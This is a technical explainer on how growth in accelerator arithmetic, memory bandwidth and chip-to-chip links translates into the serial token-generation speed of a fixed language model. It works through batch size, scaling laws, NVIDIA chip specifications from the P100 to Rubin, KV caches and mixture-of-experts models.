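# How hardware trends translate into faster running of a fixed AI model

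## Serial speed and how a fixed model produces text

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in small pieces, or tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Its output depends on its weights, billions of numbers that are adjusted during training and stay fixed once people start using the model. Nearly all language models use a design called the transformer. They run on accelerators, chips that do huge numbers of multiplications at once. The common ones are graphics processing units (GPUs), mostly from NVIDIA, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs).

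Accelerators deliver more arithmetic per dollar every year. Today's models run faster on newer chips, but usually by a smaller factor than the gain in arithmetic, because producing text one token at a time leaves much of a new chip's arithmetic capacity idle. To measure what hardware contributes, we have to keep the model the same. A fixed model is a trained model that its operator always serves with the same weights and number format, so that every possible continuation of a given prompt keeps the same probability.

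### Three things that "faster" can mean

Serial speed is the number of tokens per second that one running copy of a model produces for one request. It determines how long someone waits for a long answer, and it is the figure to compare with the speed of human thought. People also call AI faster when a data center runs more copies at once or when tokens become cheaper. Running more copies raises throughput, the total tokens per second across all of a system's requests, but can leave each request as slow as before. A lower price per token does not by itself change either rate.

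Serial speed and throughput can differ enormously on the same machine. In *Efficient LLM Inference*, Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA modelled 128 current accelerators running Llama 3 405B, an open model from Meta with 405 billion weights. If the whole system works for one user with a short text, that user gets at most 776 tokens per second. If it serves as many users as its memory allows, it produces about 337,000 tokens per second, but each user gets only 28. Serving the extra users raises throughput over 400 times and cuts serial speed by a factor of almost 28.

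### One forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the model's computation, which takes the text so far and produces the next token. LLaMA 2-13B, an older Meta model with 13 billion weights, is a manageable example. Its dimensions come from *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*, an online textbook on running large models.

The program first looks up the latest token in a table to get a list of 5,120 numbers that represents it. The list then passes through 40 layers in order, and each layer changes it in two stages. In the attention stage, the program compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from every earlier token, and the better the match, the more of that earlier token's "value" it mixes into the list. The feed-forward stage works on the current token's list alone. Almost all the arithmetic in both stages is matrix multiplication, in which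 the list is multiplied by large grids of weights. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, counts four such multiplications per layer that must run in sequence, so a 40-layer model needs 160. After the last layer, one more multiplication gives a score for each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The program turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process with the new token.

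Generating one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight, which is little work for these chips. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives an arithmetic ceiling on the order of 10,000 tokens per second for a model of 7 billion weights on an A100, a GPU from 2020. A single request runs far slower because the chip also has to read all the weights from memory for every token, which leaves its arithmetic units idle most of the time.

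### Prefill and decoding

A token attends only to the tokens before it, so its keys and values never change once the program has computed them. The program can store them in a KV cache instead of processing the whole text again for every new token. For LLaMA 2-13B, the cache takes 6.7 GB for a text of 8,192 tokens, compared with 26 GB for the weights, and the chip reads the cache again at every step.

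With the cache, the work on a request falls into two phases. Prefill processes the user's prompt and fills the cache. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can process hundreds or thousands of them together in each layer, which usually keeps its arithmetic units busy. Decoding, the phase that serial speed concerns, then produces the output one token at a time. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes prefill as inherently parallel and decoding as inherently sequential. Prefill largely determines the wait before the first token appears, and decoding determines the pace after that. Anthropic sells a faster setting for some of its Claude models, and according to its *Fast mode* documentation, the gain is in output tokens per second, not in the time to the first token.

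A second chip can't start on the next token while the first chip finishes the current one, because the next forward pass begins by looking up the token that the current pass has yet to choose. If the text so far is "The bank raised its", the next word might be "rates", "fees" or "head", and the computation for the word after that differs from the first layer onward depending on which it is. The second chip could start early only by guessing the token, which turns out to be useful and is covered in a later section. In plain decoding, K tokens therefore take K forward passes in a row (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2023, *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*).

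The wait therefore grows with the length of the output. This matters more now that many models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. At 50 tokens per second, 20,000 tokens of reasoning take almost seven minutes, even if other chips are idle. Some language models don't generate one token at a time, notably diffusion models, which draft all the tokens together and then refine them over several rounds. Ma and Patterson treat them as a fundamentally different case that mainly needs more arithmetic. Most of the evidence on speed concerns models that do generate one token at a time.

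### Batch size

Chips that would otherwise wait for memory can serve several requests in the same forward pass, and the number of requests is called the batch size. Reading the weights once then produces one new token for each request, but the chips must also read a separate KV cache for each one. How To Scale Your Model calculates the theoretical best case for LLaMA 2-13B on eight TPUs, with 8,192 tokens of text per request. The last column divides the throughput by the batch size.

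| Batch size | Time per step (ms) | Throughput (tokens/s) | Serial speed (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 201 | 201 |
| 8 | 12.1 | 659 | 82 |
| 16 | 20.3 | 788 | 49 |
| 240 | 249.1 | 964 | 4 |

A batch of 16 is about the most that fits in the memory of those eight chips, so the last row is hypothetical. The model is also an unfavorable example, since its cache is unusually large. With a cache a fifth of the size, which later designs achieve, a batch of 64 would give each request 59 tokens per second. Measurements on newer equipment show the same difference between weights and cache. Shrestha, Settlemyer and Reddy (2026), in *Decode Token Parallelism*, timed one layer of Llama 3.1 405B on eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs, with 32,000 tokens of text per request. Going from 1 request to 128 made the feed-forward stage take only 1.24 times as long, but the attention stage took 22 times as long.

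So the operator can trade serial speed against throughput without changing the hardware or the model. A figure in tokens per second is a poor measure of serial speed unless we know which trade-off the operator chose.

### Weak scaling and strong scaling

Long before language models, computer scientists distinguished weak scaling, where more hardware does more work in the same time, from strong scaling, where more hardware finishes the same work sooner. *Scalability strong and weak scaling* (2018), a tutorial from the Swedish technical university KTH, measured both with a program that draws a fractal. For a picture of fixed size, going from 1 processor thread to 24 cut the time from 3.93 seconds to 0.26, a factor of 15. When the picture grew in proportion to the number of threads, the time rose only from 3.94 seconds on 1 thread to 4.38 on 24.

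The shortfall in the fixed-size case follows from Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967. Let s be the share of a program's running time that must happen serially and p = 1 − s the share that N processors can divide among themselves. Then

speedup = 1 / (s + p/N).

KTH's example is a program that takes 20 hours, one of which can't be parallelized. Even with infinitely many processors, the program would still take an hour, so the speedup can't exceed 20 times.

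Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, thought this was far too pessimistic. His three physics programs at Sandia National Laboratories had serial shares between 0.4 and 0.8 percent. For such programs, Amdahl's formula allows a speedup of at most about 200 on 1,024 processors. He reported speedups above 1,000, which he got by letting the problems grow with the machine. He argued that people use a bigger computer to simulate a finer grid, and that hardly anyone outside academic research runs the old problem on it just to finish sooner.

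Gustafson's argument holds for a company with millions of users, because more chips can serve more requests and the extra work divides almost perfectly among them. Raising the serial speed of a fixed model is a strong-scaling problem, which is the case he set aside. The weights fix the amount of work in the next token of a single request, and asking for a longer answer doesn't help, because each extra token must wait for the ones before it.

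Davies and colleagues use the same two terms for ways of dividing a model among chips. If several chips share the work inside each layer, they can produce each token sooner. If each chip holds a different set of layers, each token still passes through the chips in turn, so throughput rises but no single user gets tokens faster. Even with the first method, adding chips eventually stops helping. Shrestha and colleagues found that going from 8 GPUs to 64 at a batch size of 128 did not speed up attention any further and made the feed-forward stage 55 percent slower, because the chips had to combine partial results over a slower network. This is worse than Amdahl's law predicts, because the law assumes that the serial part is constant, and here the communication grew with the number of chips.

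### Which changes leave the model the same

Some methods make decoding faster without changing the distribution of outputs. In the speculative decoding of Leviathan and colleagues, for example, a small model drafts several tokens ahead, the large model checks them together, and a correction step makes every possible text exactly as likely as under the large model alone. These speedups count in full towards the speed of a fixed model. Other methods produce a different model, such as distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate the larger one, and pruning, which deletes weights.

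Quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, speeds up decoding because the chip has fewer bytes to move, as SemiAnalysis' *Memory bound vs compute bound* explains. Operators use it widely, but whether the result still counts as the same model depends on the standard. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) separates two standards. Benchmark scores can stay within their normal run-to-run variation at as few as 3.3 bits per weight, down from 16. Keeping the model's output distribution nearly intact, so that the original and the copy could agree on 99 percent of tokens, takes 5 to 6 bits. Even at 99 percent, if tokens are treated as independent, the two would agree on a whole passage of 100 tokens only about 37 percent of the time.

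Benchmark scores are a poor guide to how much compression changes a model's output. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) found quantized models that scored the same as their originals but got different questions right. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 altered copies of 19 open models with the originals and counted how often the most probable token changed. The rate closely matched the amount of probability that the alteration had shifted from some tokens to others. If an alteration shifts 5 percent of the probability, the most probable token changes at roughly 5 percent of positions, whatever the copy's benchmark scores.

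There is also a practical reason to leave out quantization. Counting it as hardware progress would make the trend look steeper than it is, because the gain from going from 16 bits to 8 to 4 runs out after a few steps, and much of it is available on old chips too. Outsiders also can't always tell whether a service has quantized a model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tested 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 gave outputs with a different distribution from those of the weights Meta had released.

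A model moved to a new chip can keep the same output distribution, apart from rounding differences, but a standard of identical text would be too strict for any model to meet. Programs normally draw tokens at random, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial services vary their answers even when set to always take the most probable token. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) attributes this mainly to batch size, which affects the order in which a chip adds numbers and therefore how the results are rounded. Rounding also differs between generations of GPU, as *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes.

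### The question as one of exponents

For a fixed model, suppose that serial speed S grows in proportion to x^α, where x is some measure of the hardware. Each doubling of x then multiplies S by 2^α, so S also doubles if α is 1 and stays the same if α is 0. Differences in α compound, so ten doublings of x multiply S by 1,024 if α is 1, by 32 if α is one half, and by about 10 if α is one third.

The exponents depend on the AI model and the system, and they shift as one bottleneck gives way to another. They must add up to one, counting a halved delay as a doubled rate, because the same forward pass would finish in half the time if every arithmetic operation, memory read and message between chips took half as long. In Erdil's simplified model of a system that uses the best number of chips for speed, the exponent is about one third for memory bandwidth, the bytes per second that a chip can read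 from its memory, and about two thirds for the delay of messages between chips. Doubling memory bandwidth alone would then raise the top serial speed by roughly 26 percent.

Price-performance is the number of arithmetic operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys. Improving it does not by itself increase serial speed, because halving a chip's price does not make the chip faster. The savings increase serial speed only if the operator uses them to run smaller batches or split the model across more chips.

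## Growth rates of computing, memory and links between chips

The speed of a fixed model depends on how quickly chips do arithmetic, read memory and send messages to each other. These have improved at different rates, so we need all three rates to translate hardware progress into serial speed. All three operations rely on transistors, the tiny switches that make up every chip.

### Moore's law and the end of Dennard scaling

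Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the period to two years, and this version became known as Moore's law. The law describes only the number of components, and a chip with twice as many transistors isn't necessarily faster.

For about three decades chips did get faster as well, because of a regularity that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described in 1974. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor k and lower its voltage by the same factor. It then switches k times as fast. Its power use is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × frequency, so it changes by

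(1/k) × (1/k²) × k = 1/k².

The transistor's area also falls to 1/k² of what it was, so the chip gives off no more heat per square millimeter than before. With k = 1.4, manufacturers got twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, for the same power. Lecture slides from the OpenPOWER Foundation, citing a 1998 textbook by Dally and Poulton, give yearly rates of 49 percent more transistors per chip and 13 percent less delay in each logic gate. The shorter delay made even strictly serial programs run faster without being rewritten.

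Dennard scaling ended around 2005. Transistors kept shrinking, but at lower voltages they leaked too much current when switched off, so engineers had to hold the voltage nearly constant. At constant voltage, a faster clock overheats the chip. Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3.8 GHz in 2004, and twenty years later the fastest desktop processors reached only about 6 GHz, in short bursts. Growth in single-thread performance, the speed of a program that does one thing at a time, slowed with the clock. In the late 1990s the performance of Intel's desktop processors grew by roughly 70 percent a year, judging by a comparison in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). By the late 2010s single-thread performance was growing by a few percent a year.

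Manufacturers used the extra transistors to add units that work in parallel, most of all in GPUs. Between NVIDIA's P100 of 2016 and its H100 of 2022, clock speed rose from about 1.5 GHz to just under 2 GHz, while peak 16-bit arithmetic throughput rose 47-fold. Without Dennard scaling, this growth also requires more power and money. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the power of the top data-center GPU at 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 watts in 2025, with launch prices rising about 23 percent a year.

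The growth in arithmetic that people quote today comes almost entirely from parallel arithmetic, and plain decoding for a single user can use very little of it.

### What a dollar buys

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 percent more performance each year since 2023, a doubling every 1.7 years. It adds up the peak performance of all the chips sold in a quarter and divides by what buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars. It measures performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long counts as the same performance.

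Older estimates of growth in performance per dollar are mostly between 26 and 41 percent a year. Epoch AI's previous headline figure was about 30 percent. It covered only NVIDIA's leading chips and counted an eighth of the cost of an eight-GPU server for each, while the new estimate counts only the cost of the chip. In 2022, Epoch AI found that 32-bit operations per dollar doubled every 2.5 years across all GPUs (32 percent a year), every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning (40 percent) and every 2.95 years for the top performers (26 percent). Using launch prices, Del Sozzo and colleagues get 41 percent for 16-bit arithmetic across NVIDIA's data-center GPUs, and their growth rates for the best GPU of each year imply about 37 percent.

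Some of the difference comes from how performance is measured. A series that tracks 32-bit performance leaves out most of the gain from tensor cores, units that multiply small matrices in a single operation, which NVIDIA introduced in 2017 for 16-bit numbers. Inflation explains little of the difference, since Epoch AI's new figure is still 45 percent in nominal dollars.

I suspect the period matters most, or is at least a reason for caution when extrapolating. The new series covers only twelve quarters and essentially one change of generation, from NVIDIA's Hopper chips to Blackwell. Price-performance grew at 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Blackwell took over spending. Such gains arrive in steps, as a later section describes. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval runs from 36 to 66 percent, so the older estimates near 40 percent are consistent with it. For a ten-year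 forecast, 30 to 40 percent a year seems the safer assumption.

A bigger problem for serial speed is that all of these figures measure the price of arithmetic, and memory bandwidth per dollar has grown much more slowly. Epoch AI calculates that NVIDIA's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and does arithmetic about 200 times as fast, so a dollar buys 37 times the performance. But the GB300 reads its memory only 11 times as fast, so a dollar buys only about twice the memory bandwidth. Del Sozzo and colleagues find similarly slow growth over a longer period. Among top GPUs, bandwidth per dollar grew 5.6 percent a year, doubling in almost 13 years.

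### The memory wall

In 1995, William Wulf and Sally McKee gave the name "memory wall" to the problem of memory speed falling behind processor speed. Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) retell their argument with an example in *AI and Memory Wall*. Suppose a processor finds 80 percent of its data in a small, fast memory nearby and fetches the other 20 percent from main memory. If each of those fetches takes more than five cycles, main memory alone determines the running time, and a faster processor makes no difference.

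Gholami and colleagues compared how fast computing, memory and links between chips improved over the past two decades, starting from the kind of machine that researchers used to train a well-known handwriting recognizer in 1998. Every two years, peak arithmetic grew 3.0 times, main memory bandwidth 1.6 times and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4 times. Over 20 years, these rates compound to factors of about 60,000, 100 and 30. Shorter number formats probably explain part of the growth in arithmetic, since Gholami and colleagues attribute a gain of more than ten times to the move to 16-bit arithmetic.

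Data transfer has improved more slowly than arithmetic partly because arithmetic units fill the whole area of a chip, while data enters and leaves through a limited number of connections. In the 1998 textbook rates, the number of pins per package grew only 11 percent a year. Energy also limits data transfer. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) puts the energy needed to fetch 64 bits from off-chip memory at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the chip.

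Other estimates also show memory bandwidth growing more slowly than arithmetic speed, but the rates differ. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covered 47 accelerators and found that 32-bit arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth about every 4 years. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found the same doubling time for 16-bit arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues studied 102 NVIDIA data-center GPUs from 2007 to 2025 and found that 16-bit arithmetic speed doubled every 1.43 years and memory bandwidth every 3.4 years.

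| Estimate | Hardware and period | Arithmetic, per year | Memory bandwidth, per year | Link bandwidth, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dally and Poulton | Chips, 1998 | 71% | 28% (all off-chip) | – |
| Gholami and colleagues | Servers, about 20 years from 1998 | 73% | 26% | 18% |
| Epoch AI | 47 accelerators, 2010–2023 | 35% | 18% | – |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 102 NVIDIA GPUs, 2007–2025 | 62% | 23% | – |
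| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Best NVIDIA GPU of each year | 69% | 30% | – |

(The arithmetic rate for 1998 combines the growth in transistors with the fall in gate delay.)

Epoch AI's growth rate for arithmetic differs from the others mainly because Epoch fits its trend to ordinary arithmetic units and treats tensor cores as a separate improvement. Del Sozzo and colleagues use the performance of tensor cores for any chip that has them. They argue that this is what buyers experienced. I think they are right about the past, but their approach is less clearly right for the future, because a company can introduce tensor cores only once.

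The gap in the table existed long before anyone designed chips for language models. The rates from 1998 are almost the same as those for the best GPUs since 2007.

### Why delays improve more slowly still

Latency is the wait before the first byte of a message or a memory read arrives. When several chips share the work on one token, they exchange many small messages, and latency makes up nearly all of the time each one takes.

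Patterson (2004) found that over the preceding 20 to 25 years, the bandwidth of four technologies had improved by 120 to 2,200 times, but their latency by only 4 to 20 times. *The Landscape of Parallel Computing Research*, a later Berkeley report, states his rule of thumb that bandwidth improves by at least the square of the improvement in latency. If bandwidth doubles, latency should improve by a factor of 1.4 at most.

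Latency improves more slowly than bandwidth partly for physical reasons. Engineers can add bandwidth by laying more wires side by side, but each bit still takes as long to make the trip. No signal can cross 300 meters in less than a microsecond, and shrinking a chip's transistors doesn't speed up its long wires. In the 1998 rates, the time a signal needed to cross a chip, measured in gate delays, grew 71 percent a year. In the OpenPOWER slides' projection for GPUs from 2004 to 2014, computing capability rises 40-fold and memory bandwidth 9-fold, while memory latency falls only from 40 nanoseconds to 23.

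Patterson's rule summarizes past experience, mostly from before GPUs did this kind of work, and a designer who cared enough about latency might do better than it predicts. Buyers have seldom asked for low latency. NVIDIA's published specifications for its newest system list bandwidth for the memory and every kind of link, but no latencies. The chip comparison below therefore has no latency column, although in Erdil's model message latency matters about twice as much as memory bandwidth for top serial speed.

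### NVIDIA's chips from 2016 to 2026

Companies often compare a new chip's 4-bit arithmetic speed with its predecessor's 8-bit speed, which inflates the gain. A fixed model keeps its number format, so the table uses 16-bit arithmetic throughout. It excludes the doubling in speed that NVIDIA's chips can achieve when half of the weights are zero. The last column divides arithmetic speed by memory bandwidth, which gives the number of operations a chip must do per byte it reads to keep its arithmetic units busy.

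| Chip | Year | 16-bit arithmetic (trillion operations/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Link bandwidth (GB/s) | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 21 | 0.73 | 160 | 29 |
| V100 | 2017 | 120 | 0.90 | 300 | 133 |
| A100 (80 GB) | 2020 | 310 | 2.04 | 600 | 152 |
| H100 | 2022 | 990 | 3.35 | 900 | 296 |
| H200 | 2024 | 990 | 4.8 | 900 | 206 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,200 | 8.0 | 1,800 | 275 |
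| B300 | 2025 | 2,500 | 8.0 | 1,800 | 313 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 19.2 | 3,000 | 208 |

The arithmetic figures up to the B300 come from Epoch AI's hardware data. The link bandwidths come from a German news report, Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect*, and are totals for both directions over NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs. The Rubin row and most of the memory bandwidths come from NVIDIA's specifications. All the figures are peaks, which real programs rarely reach.

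Over the ten years from the P100 to Rubin, arithmetic speed grew by a factor of 190 (69 percent a year), memory bandwidth by a factor of 26 (39 percent a year) and link bandwidth by a factor of 19 (34 percent a year). By Patterson's rule, the delay on those links would have fallen by at most a factor of about 4.

These rates depend a lot on the first row. The V100 introduced tensor cores, and arithmetic speed rose almost sixfold in one year. If we start from the V100 instead, arithmetic speed grew 48 percent a year, memory bandwidth 40 percent and link bandwidth 29 percent. For 16-bit work, the gap between arithmetic and memory bandwidth widened mostly in two steps, with the V100 in 2017 and the H100 in 2022. Since the H100, the ratio has gone up and down with no clear trend. Link bandwidth has now fallen further behind arithmetic than memory bandwidth has. It would have grown much more slowly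 without NVLink, since PCI Express, the standard connection inside computers, went only from 32 GB/s in 2011 to 128 GB/s in 2023, according to Epoch AI.

The H200 is unusual because it has the same peak arithmetic speed and links between chips as the H100 but different memory, with 43 percent more bandwidth. It therefore adds almost nothing to a trend in peak arithmetic.

### Has HBM4 broken the bandwidth trend?

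Rubin is the first NVIDIA chip with HBM4, the latest version of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of stacked memory chips that sit next to the processor. Rubin shipments were over 1,000 racks a month in early December 2026, or about 72,000 GPUs, according to the Korean news report *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026).

Memory bandwidth per GPU grew 30 percent a year from the P100 to the B300. At that rate, a 2026 chip would have had about 10 TB/s. Rubin has 19.2 TB/s, which puts it more than two years ahead of the trend. Epoch AI's older doubling time of four years would have given a 2026 chip only about 4 TB/s. AMD's competing MI455X is specified at 23.3 TB/s.

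Much of the acceleration in memory bandwidth per GPU comes from counting two dies as one GPU. From Blackwell on, each NVIDIA "GPU" consists of two large processor dies in one package, because a single die had reached the largest size that chip-making equipment can print. Bandwidth per die was 3.35 TB/s in the H100, 4.0 TB/s in the B200 and 9.6 TB/s in Rubin. That is growth of 30 percent a year from 2022 to 2026, the same rate as between the P100 and the H100. Bandwidth per die fell below this trend with Blackwell, and HBM4 brought it back to the trend with Rubin.

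HBM4's gain will also be hard to repeat. The standard doubles the number of data pins on each stack of memory, from 1,024 to 2,048. The B200 and Rubin both carry eight stacks, so Rubin's 2.4-fold gain in memory bandwidth comes from a factor of 2 for the extra pins and only about 1.2 for faster signaling on each pin. NVIDIA originally specified 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 3.6 TB/s of link bandwidth for Rubin but later lowered both figures, as Amir (2026) reported at the end of October in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. According to Hardwareluxx, the pin speed fell from 11.7 to 9.6 gigabits per second, and the links had to slow down because their signals were not clean enough at the planned frequency. The memory may be able to run faster than it does in Rubin. Micron says its HBM4 runs at over 11 gigabits per second per pin and delivers more than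 2.8 TB/s per stack, as Tom's Hardware's *Micron enters high-volume production of HBM4 for Nvidia Vera Rubin* reports, while Rubin uses 2.4 TB/s per stack.

I would treat HBM4 as a large one-time step, because one generation can't establish a new growth rate. The best guess for growth after it is still around 30 percent a year.

The step from the B300 to Rubin also helps some fixed models more than others. Rubin is only 1.6 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic. Memory bandwidth grew by more than that, so the number of operations per byte fell from 313 to 208. In 8-bit arithmetic Rubin is 3.9 times as fast, which outpaces the growth in bandwidth. A model's serial speed can still rise by as much as memory bandwidth does in either format, but an 8-bit model leaves more of the new arithmetic capacity idle.

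### The world's total and the speed of one copy

Worldwide totals grow much faster than any of these. The total memory bandwidth of all AI chips shipped since 2022 reached about 70 million TB/s at the end of 2025 and had been growing by a factor of 4.1 a year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI calculates this total by multiplying the number of chips of each type by the bandwidth of one chip, so it grows with both. If bandwidth per chip grows 30 to 55 percent a year, the number of chips must be growing by a factor of about 3.

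Only the growth per chip can make one copy of a model faster on the same number of chips. The total is equivalent to about 21 million H100s, but a request running on an eight-H100 server can use only that server's 27 TB/s of memory bandwidth. Epoch AI presents the total as a rough proxy for the world's capacity to serve AI models, which is a matter of throughput. The total also includes shipped chips that are not running yet, and it starts from zero in 2022, which makes early growth look steeper.

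The same caution applies to computing power. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, reports that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, while performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49. Higher spending accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.7.

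## The memory-read limit on one chip

The simplest case is a model that fits into one chip's memory and processes a short text, so the KV cache hardly matters. The chip has to reread all the weights from memory in every forward pass, because its caches hold only tens of megabytes. It also does two arithmetic operations per weight for each request in the batch.

Let N be the number of weights, p the bytes per weight, b the batch size, B the memory bandwidth and C the chip's arithmetic operations per second. The chip can read the next weights while it multiplies with the current ones, so the slower of the two jobs determines the time. Erdil starts from this formula:

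token time = max(pN/B, 2Nb/C)

Serial speed is one divided by the token time.

### The critical batch size

Only the arithmetic term grows with the batch. The two terms are equal at the critical batch size,

b* = pC/(2B).

The size of the model cancels out. With 16-bit weights, p is 2 bytes, so b* equals C/B, the number of operations per byte in the earlier table of NVIDIA's chips. For an H100, b* is 296 requests. The H100 NVL version has a lower ratio because its memory is faster and its arithmetic slower, and *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) puts that ratio at 214.

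Below the critical batch size, C has no effect on the token time, so doubling a chip's arithmetic speed without changing its memory would not speed up token generation. The H200 differs from the H100 only in its memory, and the formula predicts that its serial speed is 43 percent higher at small batches. Above the critical batch size, arithmetic is the bottleneck, and each extra request slows down all the others.

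### An 8-billion-parameter model

A model with 8 billion weights at 16 bits takes up 16 GB. The table applies the formula to four chips. The third column is the most tokens per second that memory reads allow, and the fourth is what arithmetic alone would allow for a single request.

| Chip | Time to read the weights (ms) | Memory ceiling (tokens/s) | Arithmetic ceiling (tokens/s) | Critical batch size |
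|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 7.8 | 127 | 19,400 | 152 |
| H100 | 4.8 | 209 | 61,900 | 296 |
| B200 | 2.0 | 500 | 137,500 | 275 |
| Rubin | 0.83 | 1,200 | 250,000 | 208 |

The B200's arithmetic speed is about 7 times the A100's, and its memory ceiling is about 4 times as high. A B200 that serves one request at its memory ceiling uses less than 0.4 percent of its arithmetic capacity.

Below the critical batch size, serial speed is proportional to memory bandwidth and doesn't depend on arithmetic speed. If bandwidth per chip grows about 30 percent a year, this limit on serial speed doubles roughly every 2.6 years.

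### Long texts

For longer texts, the chip has to read the KV cache as well as the weights. In Llama 3 8B, the cache takes up 131 KB per token of text at 16 bits. Patel and Singh calculate 0.54 GB for a text of 4,096 tokens and 17.2 GB for 128K tokens (131,072). If K is the size of one request's cache, the memory term becomes

(pN + bK)/B.

At a context length of 128K tokens, the cache is slightly larger than the weights, so the ceiling for a single request falls by about half, from 209 to 101 tokens per second on an H100 and from 500 to 241 on a B200. The ratio between the two chips stays the same because each chip reads both the weights and the cache from the same memory.

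Because each request has its own cache, a larger batch also increases memory reads. On an H100, each extra request to this model adds about 16 microseconds of arithmetic. Reading its cache takes 0.04 microseconds per token of text, or about 16 microseconds at roughly 400 tokens. For longer texts, memory reads take more time than arithmetic over the whole forward pass, at any batch size. The weight multiplications alone still have a critical batch size, but the memory would usually fill up before the batch reached it. An 80 GB H100 has room for at most about 120 requests of 4,096 tokens alongside the weights.

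How much the cache matters depends on the model's design. Llama 3 8B uses grouped-query attention, in which several queries share one key and one value. Command-R, a 35-billion-parameter model from Cohere without this feature, needs 1.3 MB of cache per token. *LLM inference speed of light* (2024) points out that generating the last token of a 200,000-token text would require reading 260 GB of cache, compared with 70 GB of weights. DeepSeek-V3 stores a compressed version of the keys and values, which shrinks the cache but roughly quadruples the arithmetic in attention. Erdil notes that arithmetic tends to limit the speed of such models on long texts, so a chip with more compute could speed them up.

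### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, the feed-forward stage is divided into many blocks, or experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Cohere's *Inside the megakernel serving engine for North Mini Code* (2026) gives a worked example. North Mini Code has 30 billion weights, but each token uses only 8 of its 128 experts, for a total of 3.3 billion weights. For a single request with 8,000 tokens of text, the chip reads 6.6 GB of weights and about 0.5 GB of cache per token, so the ceiling on an H100 is about 470 tokens per second. A dense model (one without experts) with 30 billion weights would have a ceiling of about 55 tokens per second.

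Larger batches erode this advantage, because different requests need different experts. Suppose that requests pick experts independently and evenly, and let s be the total number of experts divided by the number each token uses. Erdil's estimate for the share of experts that a batch needs is then

1 − (1 − 1/s)^b.

North Mini Code has an s of 16, so the share is 6 percent for one request, 40 percent for 8 and 87 percent for 32. Cohere found that real requests often pick the same experts, which keeps the share below these figures. *XShare* (2026) reports 62 percent at a batch size of 32 and 95 percent at 64.

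A dense model with short texts can process more requests at once without losing serial speed until it reaches the critical batch size. A mixture-of-experts model slows down from the second request on, because added requests can use different experts, whose weights the chip must also read. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) reports that at moderate batch sizes, the time for an expert layer is roughly proportional to the number of different experts in use. Once the batch uses nearly all the experts, further requests add little reading, but the batch must grow much larger before arithmetic takes as long as reading. The chip then reads all the weights while each request uses only a fraction of them, so the critical batch size is larger than a dense model's by the ratio of total to active weights. For North Mini Code on an H100, it is about 2,700 requests. Extra arithmetic speed is therefore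 even less useful for these models than for dense ones.

### An experiment on four GPUs

These ceilings all assume that the chip reads memory continuously at its rated peak speed. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) tested this assumption at batch size 1 on four NVIDIA GPUs, from the small L4 to the H100. Chen ran three open models with 7 to 8 billion 16-bit weights at four text lengths from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, using PyTorch, the standard programming library for AI, on rented cloud machines. For each combination, Chen discarded the first 5 tokens and took the median time of the next 30. Four of the 48 combinations failed because the L4 ran out of memory.

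The table gives the results for Qwen-2.5-7B with 2,048 tokens of text. The minimum time is weights plus cache divided by rated bandwidth.

| GPU | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Minimum token time (ms) | Measured token time (ms) | Share of bandwidth used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 300 | 51.2 | 63.2 | 81% |
| L40S | 864 | 17.8 | 24.6 | 72% |
| A100 | 2,039 | 7.5 | 24.2 | 31% |
| H100 | 3,350 | 4.6 | 17.0 | 27% |

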